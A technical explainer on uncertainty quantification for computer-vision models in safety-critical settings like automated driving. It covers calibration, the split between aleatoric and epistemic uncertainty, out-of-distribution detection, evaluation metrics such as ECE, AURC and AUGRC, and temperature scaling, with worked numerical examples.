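# Uncertainty quantification in computer vision for safety-critical perception, and the UNCV workshops

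## What a vision model predicts, and what it can be uncertain about

Uncertainty quantification in computer vision covers methods by which a program that interprets images also estimates how far a user should trust the interpretation. The image may come from a car's front camera or a hospital scanner, and the interpretation may be one label for the whole picture, a box around each object, or a class for every pixel. These estimates matter most where another machine acts on the output before a person has checked it, as in automated driving. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, opens with the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Kendall and Gal argued that a high uncertainty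 on that output might have led to a better decision, which is plausible but can't be tested.

Five years later, in 2022, the organisers of the first workshop on Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision (UNCV), held at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), wrote that most models still could not reason about the confidence of their predictions. They asked for methods that "know when they do not know". The workshop has met every year since.

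### One street image, step by step

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel in an image. Each image in Cityscapes, a standard dataset of labelled driving scenes, is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about 2.1 million in total. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) describes a typical current pipeline for segmenting an image of this size.

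A feature extractor first cuts the image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers that mix them, so that the numbers for a patch of grey also carry information about the kerb next to it. Landgraf and colleagues reuse the extractor of SAM2 (Segment Anything Model 2), a network pre-trained on a very large image collection. A decoder then merges the coarse and fine features, and a final layer produces nineteen raw scores, called logits, for each pixel, one for each class in the dataset, such as road, person, car or vegetation. A Cityscapes image yields just under 40 million logits.

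The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of one pixel into $K$ positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The program assigns each pixel the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the softmax confidence. Most published comparisons of segmentation models evaluate only the resulting class map. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted and true regions of each class overlap and doesn't take confidence into account.

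Mask2Former outputs a fixed number of candidate objects, each with a class distribution and a mask that marks where in the image the object lies. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) used it for a large comparison of uncertainty estimates. An object detector outputs boxes, each with coordinates and class scores. Both kinds of model can be wrong about an object's class and, separately, about its location.

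### Why softmax confidence is not yet a probability

If a pixel has logits of 4 for person, 2 for rider and 1 for pole, and we ignore the other sixteen classes, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Nothing in the formula makes the first number an 84% chance that the pixel belongs to a person. Doubling all three logits keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence for person to 0.98. Subtracting 10 from all three doesn't change the output, even though every raw score is much lower. Softmax only compares the listed classes with one another, so it can't assign a probability to "none of these".

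Researchers therefore have to measure whether the numbers match real frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) stated the standard that about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be right. A model is calibrated if it meets this standard at every confidence level. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

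They attribute this to the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to do so. In one of their runs, the probabilities predicted for test images got worse, as measured by this loss, while the classification error on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

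Some newer image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary test images, so "neural networks are overconfident", the usual summary for years, is now out of date as a general statement. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet, the large standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that their confidence was lower than their accuracy. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Corrupting the images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which made the older models more overconfident and brought the newer ones closer to calibration. These models classify whole images, so the figures do not carry over to street segmentation, but there too a softmax confidence of 0.9 can correspond to different accuracies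 in different networks, or in clear weather and fog.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's softmax confidence tends to 1 as an input moves outwards in almost any direction, even where the network has seen no data. ReLU units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function inside each. A straight line outwards from any input eventually enters one region and stays there, and from then on each logit changes at its own constant rate. In almost every direction, the gap between one logit and the rest therefore grows without limit. The paper notes that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It does show that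 confidence need not fall as inputs become less like the training data.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Kendall and Gal divided uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the observation, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model, and in their words it "can be explained away given enough data".

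Their illustrations come from CamVid, a small set of labelled road scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the outlines of objects and on objects far from the camera. A pixel on the edge of a distant pedestrian may contain part of a coat and part of a wall, and more training images would not settle which label is correct. They illustrated epistemic uncertainty with a scene in which the model failed to segment the footpath. Epistemic uncertainty was high there and aleatoric uncertainty was not, because the footpath was visible enough but the model had not learned to recognise that sort.

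They also tested whether the two quantities behave as their definitions require. They trained on a quarter, a half and all of CamVid's 367 training images. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty from a noise level that the network learned to output, and epistemic uncertainty from the spread between repeated runs with randomly chosen units switched off. As the training set grew, average epistemic variance on the test scenes fell from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36 thousandths, while aleatoric entropy showed no trend (0.106, 0.156 and 0.111). When they gave the street-trained model pictures of indoor rooms, epistemic variance rose to 11.8 thousandths. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar input and aleatoric uncertainty does not.

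The second half of that conclusion fits their own numbers badly, because aleatoric entropy on the indoor pictures also more than doubled, to 0.264. Epistemic variance on those pictures was also slightly higher for the model trained on all of CamVid's street scenes than for the one trained on a quarter of them (11.8 against 10.9). In a parallel experiment on depth estimation, the extra data did reduce it, so these few figures prove little either way.

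Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, has since shown with a small example that the difficulty is one of principle. The example has two places and a hidden bit that is either 0 or 1. At the first place, every label is a fair coin flip, whatever the bit. At the second, the label equals the bit. If all the training data comes from the first place, uncertainty about labels at the second stays at its maximum however much data there is, but one observation from the second place removes it completely. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. Similarly, more footage from dry roads may do nothing to reduce a driving system's uncertainty in snow. The definition of epistemic uncertainty that works in practice is therefore uncertainty that more *suitable* data could reduce.

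The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the equipment. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. The uncertainty from that distant pedestrian's blurred outline is irreducible with one camera, but a car that also has a laser scanner may be able to resolve it.

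### Familiar objects in strange conditions, and strange objects

Unfamiliar input comes in two forms that call for different responses. Distribution shift, as used here, is a difference between the training images and those the model receives in use, such as night, fog or snow, while the classes stay the same. The model will probably be less accurate on these familiar classes under the new conditions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) object belongs to a class that was absent from the training labels, such as a bicycle when no training image had that label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, calling them covariate shift and semantic shift respectively.

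When a car is seen through snow, the right output is still "car", with whatever confidence the view justifies. When an object belongs to a class the model has no label for, every available answer is wrong, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction. But softmax produces probabilities that sum to one across the model's nineteen classes, so a sofa lying in the road is classified as some mixture of car, wall and road, or quite possibly as one of these with high confidence.

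Both forms can occur in the same image, and detectors confuse them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that the leading methods of the time relied so heavily on changes in image conditions that they could easily mistake known classes under new conditions for unknown ones. A simple model of low-level image statistics, which did not represent objects, detected the change in conditions almost perfectly. On a road, a detector with this fault would flag ordinary cars as unknown whenever the weather changed.

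### Splitting the entropy of several predictions

Several predictions for the same pixel can, in principle, show whether a softmax value near 0.5 comes from an ambiguous image or from a gap in training, which a single softmax output cannot. The predictions may come from several networks trained separately on the same task (a deep ensemble) or from repeated randomised runs of one network. Each network or run is called a member.

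The usual measure of spread is entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for a yes-or-no question is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. For $M$ members with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{mean entropy of the members}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

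The middle term is how undecided the members are individually, and the convention treats it as aleatoric. The mutual information $I$ is what remains: the amount one would learn about the answer, on average, from finding out which member to rely on. It is zero when all members agree, and the convention treats it as epistemic. Here is the sum for two members and the question "pedestrian or not", with each member's probability for "pedestrian":

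| Member A | Member B | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Two members that both predict 0.5 have the same average and the same total entropy as two that predict 0.99 and 0.01, so the average alone can't distinguish the two pixels. The split can distinguish a pixel where both predictions indicate an ambiguous image from one where each prediction is nearly certain but they contradict each other.

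The remaining pairs show where the method is weak. Members at 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite answers, yet the mutual information is only 0.020. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a known failing. The measure stays low when members disagree but each one's output is spread across the possible answers. Two members at 0.99 produce low values throughout, and would do so even if there were no pedestrian, because networks trained on the same images can agree and still be wrong.

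Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, take the objection further. People want the epistemic term to measure how much uncertainty would fall if the model received unlimited new data. They show that mutual information computed from a finite training set can be far off as an estimate of that reduction. They trace much of the confusion to Kendall and Gal, who in their view used each of the two words for several different mathematical quantities. In experiments on ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found no existing method whose two estimates kept the kinds of uncertainty apart. The equation is exact, but labelling its terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" is doubtful.

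### Three uses, and why one number rarely serves them all

Smith and Ferrie judged uncertainty estimates on real and simulated street scenes by how useful they were for three tasks. The first is calibration, which means that predictions made with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. A planner that weighs a possible pedestrian against the downsides of braking hard needs this because it uses the number itself in its calculation. The second is failure detection, which means using uncertainty to pick out wrong predictions, so that the car can slow down or, as Guo and colleagues proposed, rely more on its other sensors. The third is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means giving higher uncertainty to objects outside the training classes than to objects inside them.

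An estimate can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose a model labels 90% of pixels correctly and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every pixel. It is perfectly calibrated on those images, but its confidence can't help find the mistakes, because correct and wrong pixels get the same value. Suppose another model assigns 0.99 to every correct pixel and 0.98 to every wrong one. A threshold between the two values catches every error, but a planner that treated 0.98 as the probability of a correct label would greatly underestimate the chance of error. Neither example includes an unknown object, so these scores don't show how either model would handle one.

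Milder versions occur in experiments. On Cityscapes, Landgraf and colleagues found that their plain network, run once per image with no added uncertainty method, was well calibrated, but it came second to last of five approaches on a separate test of whether it was uncertain about the pixels it got wrong and certain about those it got right. Smith and Ferrie found that combining varied samples was most promising for calibration but otherwise did not beat simpler alternatives.

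High uncertainty is an unreliable sign of an unknown object because it has many ordinary causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) compares detection maps for street scenes recorded by laser scanner. In one scene, the total entropy of a deep ensemble was high along the border between pavement and vegetation, so the detector marked the border as unknown, but it missed a placard that really was unknown. The comparison covers only four scenes and the paper proposes a competing method, so it cannot show how often this happens. As in the table above, total entropy combines the ambiguity of a border with the disagreement over a strange object, and a threshold on the sum cannot separate the two. The same map may still be a fair guide to segmentation mistakes, since models are likely to make them at borders.

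## How an uncertainty estimate is scored

Annotators can label the class of each pixel in a street image, but they can't label how uncertain a network should have been about it. Researchers can partly check estimates of aleatoric uncertainty against labels. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth et al., 2024) compared a model's uncertainty on chest scans with the places where four people's outlines of the same lung nodules differed. *probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) tested some methods on datasets whose labels are distributions over outcomes. But Cityscapes has only one label per pixel, and no number of annotators would reveal what a network has failed to learn. Researchers therefore score an uncertainty estimate by how well it serves a particular use.

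### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. The calculation sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence. For each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ predictions, it compares the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(b)$, with the share of correct predictions, $\text{acc}(b)$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

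Take 1,000 pixels. The model labels 900 of them with a mean confidence of 0.95 and gets 93% right. It labels the other 100 with a mean confidence of 0.60 and gets 30% right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$$

The model's confidences are off by about five points on average, but by two points on the large group of pixels and thirty on the small one. Road, buildings and vegetation fill most of a street image, so the 100 pixels in the small group could be the pedestrians, and a planner would treat the labels there as twice as reliable as they are.

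Kahl and colleagues used a variant, average calibration error, which gives every bin the same weight. On these pixels it is 0.16. The small group now counts as much as the large one, but so would a bin of three pixels, where the accuracy is mostly noise. Neither version detects errors that cancel within a bin. If the model is right on all of one half of the 900 confident pixels and on 86% of the other half, the bin's accuracy is still 93%.

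The same network can have two quite different calibration errors on the same image, depending on what counts as a correct prediction. Smith and Ferrie applied expected calibration error (ECE) to two tasks, keeping it "despite its flaws" because it is so widely used. In semantic segmentation, a pixel is correct if its class is right. In panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects of the same class, they required the right class, the right object and enough overlap between the predicted object and a labelled one.

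### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

ECE also can't distinguish a more informative calibrated model from a less informative one. Suppose half of a set of doubtful pixels show a pedestrian 90% of the time, and the other half 50% of the time. Model A outputs 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second. Model B doesn't separate the two halves and outputs 0.7 for every pixel. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of zero.

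Two older scores do distinguish them. Write $p_{i,k}$ for the probability that the model gives to class $k$ at pixel $i$, $y_i$ for the true class, and $[y_i = k]$ for a quantity that is 1 when $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{i,k} - [y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

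Model A has an expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.509 and a Brier score of 0.34, compared with 0.611 and 0.42 for model B. Lower is better for both measures.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. To see why, suppose the classes at some kind of pixel really occur with frequencies $q_k$ and the model reports $p_k$. The expected scores are

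$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = H[q] + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}] = \sum_k q_k(1-q_k) + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

In each case the first term doesn't depend on the report, and the other term is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a pedestrian is present 70% of the time and the score is the absolute difference between the reported probability $p$ and the outcome. The expected score is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so selecting models by this score would favor overconfident ones.

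The two proper rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize giving the true class a very low probability. In the NLL, a pixel whose true class got a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum, as much as about 130 pixels whose true class got 0.9. A single pixel can add at most 2 to the sum in the Brier score.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that proper scoring rules mix calibration with ranking (whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones), so an improvement could come from either. They also object that these rules require probabilities, which excludes any method that outputs some other kind of number. Both objections are fair if the aim is to catch errors. For a planner that calculates with the probabilities, a proper scoring rule is close to the right test.

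### Ranking scores, and what happens when the object is rare

Flagging wrong pixels or unknown objects requires only an ordering. Call the cases that the system should flag positive (wrong predictions in failure detection, pixels on unknown objects in OOD detection) and the rest negative. Let $s$ be the uncertainty score, and let the system flag everything with $s \ge t$. The true positive rate $\text{TPR}(t)$, also called recall, is the share of positives that it flags. The false positive rate $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of negatives that it flags. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it has a simple meaning:

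$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Here $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scores of a randomly chosen positive and a randomly chosen negative. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. FPR@95 looks at one point on the curve:

$$\text{FPR@95} = \text{FPR}(t_{95}), \quad \text{where } \text{TPR}(t_{95}) = 0.95$$

Kahl and colleagues fault Kendall and Gal for comparing only the raw uncertainty of street scenes and indoor pictures. A few indoor pictures with enormous values can raise the indoor average even when most overlap with the street scenes, which AUROC would reveal. When Kahl and colleagues measured AUROC, epistemic measures separated shifted images from ordinary ones better than aleatoric measures or total entropy on toy shapes, lung scans and driving scenes. The advantage varied a lot in size and was largest where the labels were most ambiguous. Aleatoric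 measures were less dependable. They matched the ambiguity built into the toy shapes but had no clear advantage over epistemic measures on the lung scans.

AUROC and FPR@95 use rates calculated separately for positives and negatives, so neither accounts for how rare the positives are. This matters on a road. If an obstacle covers 0.1% of a 2-million-pixel image, a detector that catches 95% of the obstacle at a false positive rate of 5% has an AUROC of at least 0.90, but it flags about 100,000 pixels wrongly and only 1,900 correctly.

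| | Pixels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| On the obstacle | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Elsewhere | 1,998,000 | 99,900 |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are positive:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1{,}900}{1{,}900 + 99{,}900} \approx 1.9\%$$

More than 98% of the flagged pixels are false alarms. For half of them to be genuine at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

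This is why papers on road obstacles report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) beside AUROC. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area is the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, so a method has to beat 0.001 here instead of 0.5. AUPRC also changes with the size of the objects, so a detector that scores 0.6 on images with large obstacles isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.4 on images with tiny ones. The BRAVO challenge at the UNCV workshops combined several of these scores into one index.

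None of them determines where to set the threshold, either. FPR@95 uses the threshold that catches exactly 95% of the positives in the test set, and a researcher can find it only because the test set has labels. To set a car's threshold the same way, an engineer would need labelled examples of the unknown objects the car will meet. Jaeger and colleagues note that researchers often neglect the final step of setting a threshold even for ordinary misclassifications.

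### Risk, coverage and the dispute over AURC

A further complication in failure detection is that the positives are the model's own mistakes. If a method for estimating confidence also changes the classifier, it changes which test examples count as positives. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to spot.

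Their remedy was the risk-coverage curve. Suppose the system keeps a prediction when its confidence $g(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and otherwise rejects it. Coverage is the share of predictions it keeps. (Conformal prediction uses the same word for the share of predicted sets that contain the true answer.) With $\ell_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the selective risk is the error rate among the predictions kept:

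$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i [g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

A useful confidence score makes the risk fall as the system rejects more. The area under the curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. If $E_t$ is the number of errors among the $t$ most confident predictions, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{E_t}{t}$$

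A lower score is better, and a model can improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by ranking them better. For segmentation, Kahl and colleagues replaced the zero-or-one error with one minus the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, while Smith and Ferrie used mean intersection over union (mIoU).

Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet, which adds a small network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a higher failure AUROC than softmax confidence averaged over MC dropout runs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC, at 0.0670 against ConfidNet's 0.0727 on CIFAR-100.

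They then ran the comparison widely, with ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method beat plain softmax confidence across that range. Methods designed for OOD detection won where the images showed new classes and mostly lost elsewhere. One of them measures how far an image lies from the training images in the feature space of a Vision Transformer. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the AURC in thousandths was:

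| Test images | Distance in feature space | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| Corrupted | 83.4 | 69.0 |
| With new classes from CIFAR-10 | 219 | 238 |

This was a problem for out-of-distribution (OOD) research presented as a way to catch a classifier's failures, because the usual OOD test labels each image as familiar or unfamiliar and rewards a method for not flagging familiar images, even those the classifier gets wrong.

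They also found that rounding made many softmax baselines worse than necessary. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax of the top class becomes exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17, so predictions with leads of 20 and 40 get the same score. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, changing only the softmax computation to 64-bit raised the failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. If a paper doesn't state the precision it used, a new method's lead of a few points over a softmax baseline may come from rounding.

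Two years later, three of the four authors co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024), which withdrew the recommendation of AURC and showed that AURC weights the few most confident errors very heavily. An error at rank $r$, counting from the most confident, adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=r}^{N}\frac{1}{t}$ to the total. With 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 therefore counts about eleven times as much as one at rank 501.

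Their replacement, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the errors by all $N$ predictions instead of only those kept:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{E_t}{N}$$

This is the rate of undetected failures, averaged over thresholds. An error at rank 1 now counts twice as much as one at rank 501. Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that connects it to accuracy ($a$) and failure AUROC:

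$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

So a gain in either quantity, with the other fixed, always improves the score. AURC does not guarantee this. A small case with 20 predictions shows how far apart the two can be:

| System | Ranks of its errors | Accuracy | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 95% | 0.180 | 0.050 |
| B | 11, 12, 13 | 85% | 0.087 | 0.068 |

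The system with three errors scores twice as well on AURC as System A, which has one. System A's error is its most confident prediction, so its selective risk is 100% when it keeps one prediction, 50% when it keeps two, and so on. These low coverage levels dominate the average, even though a car that discarded 90% of its predictions would be unusable.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and changing the metric altered the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method rose from eighth place to third. They traced its poor AURC to a handful of confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A metric that gives heavy weight to the most confident errors can therefore penalise a method for annotators' mistakes.

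Still, there is a case for the heavy weight AURC gives to confident errors. No threshold can catch an error made at maximum confidence, and in a vehicle such an error is arguably more than twice as bad as an average one. But if that is the concern, it would be better to state the weight explicitly than to accept whatever weight a sum of $1/t$ produces.

Most benchmarks from 2026 have not switched to AUGRC. Smith and Ferrie report AURC, and Hofman and colleagues report the area under a curve of accuracy against rejection rate, which Traub and colleagues class as equivalent. The rankings in both benchmarks may change under AUGRC too.

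In newer studies, how hard softmax is to beat depends on the task. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting its own errors but clearly worse than a deep ensemble at detecting images far from the training data. This fits the earlier result. On driving scenes, Smith and Ferrie found that the plain network performed best only at failure detection in panoptic segmentation. These two studies are especially useful as checks because the Jaeger, Traub and Kahl studies come from overlapping teams at the German Cancer Research Center.

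### From pixel scores to an image score

A segmentation network produces one uncertainty value per pixel, but many decisions concern the whole image, such as whether to send a scan to a doctor or which frames from a test drive to label next. Kahl and colleagues argue that failure detection should work at the image level, since it is hard to see who would review individual pixels. Pixel-level scores are still useful in driving, because a vehicle can respond to one uncertain region in a frame. Image-level decisions require combining the pixel values, which can number two million, into a single score.

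Taking the mean of the per-pixel uncertainties, the obvious way to score an image, can hide a small region of high uncertainty. Suppose a hazy but harmless image has an uncertainty of 0.05 at every pixel, and another image has 0.04 everywhere except on an obstacle of 2,000 pixels, where it is 0.90. The obstacle image has a mean of 0.041, so it ranks as safer. If the score is instead the highest average within any window of 10 by 10 pixels, the obstacle image gets 0.90 and the hazy one 0.05. However, under that rule one blurred kerb can determine the score of the whole image.

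*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) analyses several rules for combining pixel uncertainties into one score. Averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold can give a lower score when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.5 and two pixels at 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.9, but if the second pixel rises to 0.6, the score drops to 0.75. Averaging the most uncertain 5% of pixels gives a different score if low-uncertainty background is cropped out. Averaging within each predicted class first, and then across classes, keeps a large region such as the road from outweighing a pedestrian, but it relies on a class map that may be wrong.

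Sums are even riskier for images with a single object. Kahl and colleagues found that the summed uncertainty of a lung scan followed the size of the nodule, so ranking scans by uncertainty ranked them by nodule size. In their tests on malignant nodules, changing the aggregation rule affected the OOD results more than varying the other parts of the method did. A paper that compares a new measure against baselines with a poor aggregation rule may therefore credit the wrong component.

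Guarino and colleagues tested the rules on ten shifts, from microscope slides to street scenes, with pixel scores from MC dropout. For OOD detection, the mean was close to random guessing on six of the ten. The best rules were class averages and a rule that combines several scores, learns which combinations are normal for familiar images and flags unusual ones. For failure detection, the best rule averages the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the model has labelled foreground. The above-threshold mean came last on OOD detection but still did well at finding failures, where the errors clustered along uncertain outlines.

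The mean did better on street scenes. Both groups trained a network on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and used real photographs from Cityscapes as the shifted data. Guarino and colleagues found the mean competitive there, and when Kahl and colleagues used uncertainty to choose images for labelling, summing it over the whole image worked better than taking the highest patch. But moving from a game to real photographs changes every part of the picture, which is the case a mean handles best, so these results are poor evidence of how well it would detect a single lost tyre on a familiar road.

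Smith and Ferrie came closer to that case by comparing pairs of images that were identical except for an inserted object. They tried both the whole-image and patch rules and 11 uncertainty measures, and reported the best result for each configuration. A car's measure and rule have to be chosen before it meets the object, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

Because the rule is applied to finished uncertainty maps, trying several rules takes almost no extra work, and Kahl and colleagues recommend doing so for each dataset. Guarino and colleagues offer their combined rule as a default for when nobody knows what the failures will look like. The combined rule needs a large, representative set of familiar images. If that set contains no rain, a wet road may well count as unusual.

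## Estimates from a single pass through one network

A car's camera delivers many images a second, so running a network several times on each one takes a lot of computation. Many methods instead estimate uncertainty from a single run. The simplest corrects the softmax confidence after training. Others train the network to output a variance or an amount of evidence with each prediction. Still others check how closely the network's internal features for a new image resemble those of its training images.

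### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed dividing every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94 at $T = 1$ and 0.74 at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the predicted class, the accuracy and the mIoU stay the same.

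To fit $T$, an engineer freezes the network, runs it on held-out labelled images and picks the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL). Writing $\beta = 1/T$, the loss on one pixel with true class $y$ is $-\beta z_y + \ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$. At the best temperature the derivative of the average loss is zero, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

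The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the model's probabilities were correct. For an overconfident model the right side is too large, and raising $T$ shrinks it until the two sides are equal. If every held-out pixel had logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the three classes were correct 74%, 16% and 10% of the time, the fitted temperature would be about 2. The loss is convex in $\beta$, so any minimum a search finds is the global one, and Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations.

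In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections could do far worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. The results include a few exceptions to Guo and colleagues' statement that temperature scaling beat every other method on the vision tasks. On a set of car photographs, for example, histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, had an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 2.4% for temperature scaling.

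Temperature scaling can change how pixels rank by confidence, even though it preserves the order of the classes at each pixel. For example, in a model with nineteen classes, pixel A might have one rival class with a logit 1 below the top logit and the rest far lower, while at pixel B all eighteen rivals are 4 below the top.

| | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel A (one close rival) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
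| Pixel B (eighteen distant rivals) | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Pixel A looks slightly more uncertain than pixel B at $T = 1$, but pixel B looks much more uncertain at $T = 2$. Recalibration can therefore also improve or worsen how well confidence identifies errors, but only when there are more than two classes.

### One temperature for all weathers

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution. For images from a car, that assumption fails whenever the weather changes. If pixels with logits of 4, 1 and 0 are classified correctly 74% of the time in sunshine and 50% of the time in fog, a temperature of 2 gives a confidence of 0.74 in both, because the formula uses only the logits from each image.

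*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) made it widely known that good calibration on clean images may not carry over to corrupted ones. The study measured the calibration of image classifiers on test photographs corrupted with increasing severity. Temperature scaling did well on clean images, but its calibration got worse as the corruption increased, while deep ensembles remained better calibrated.

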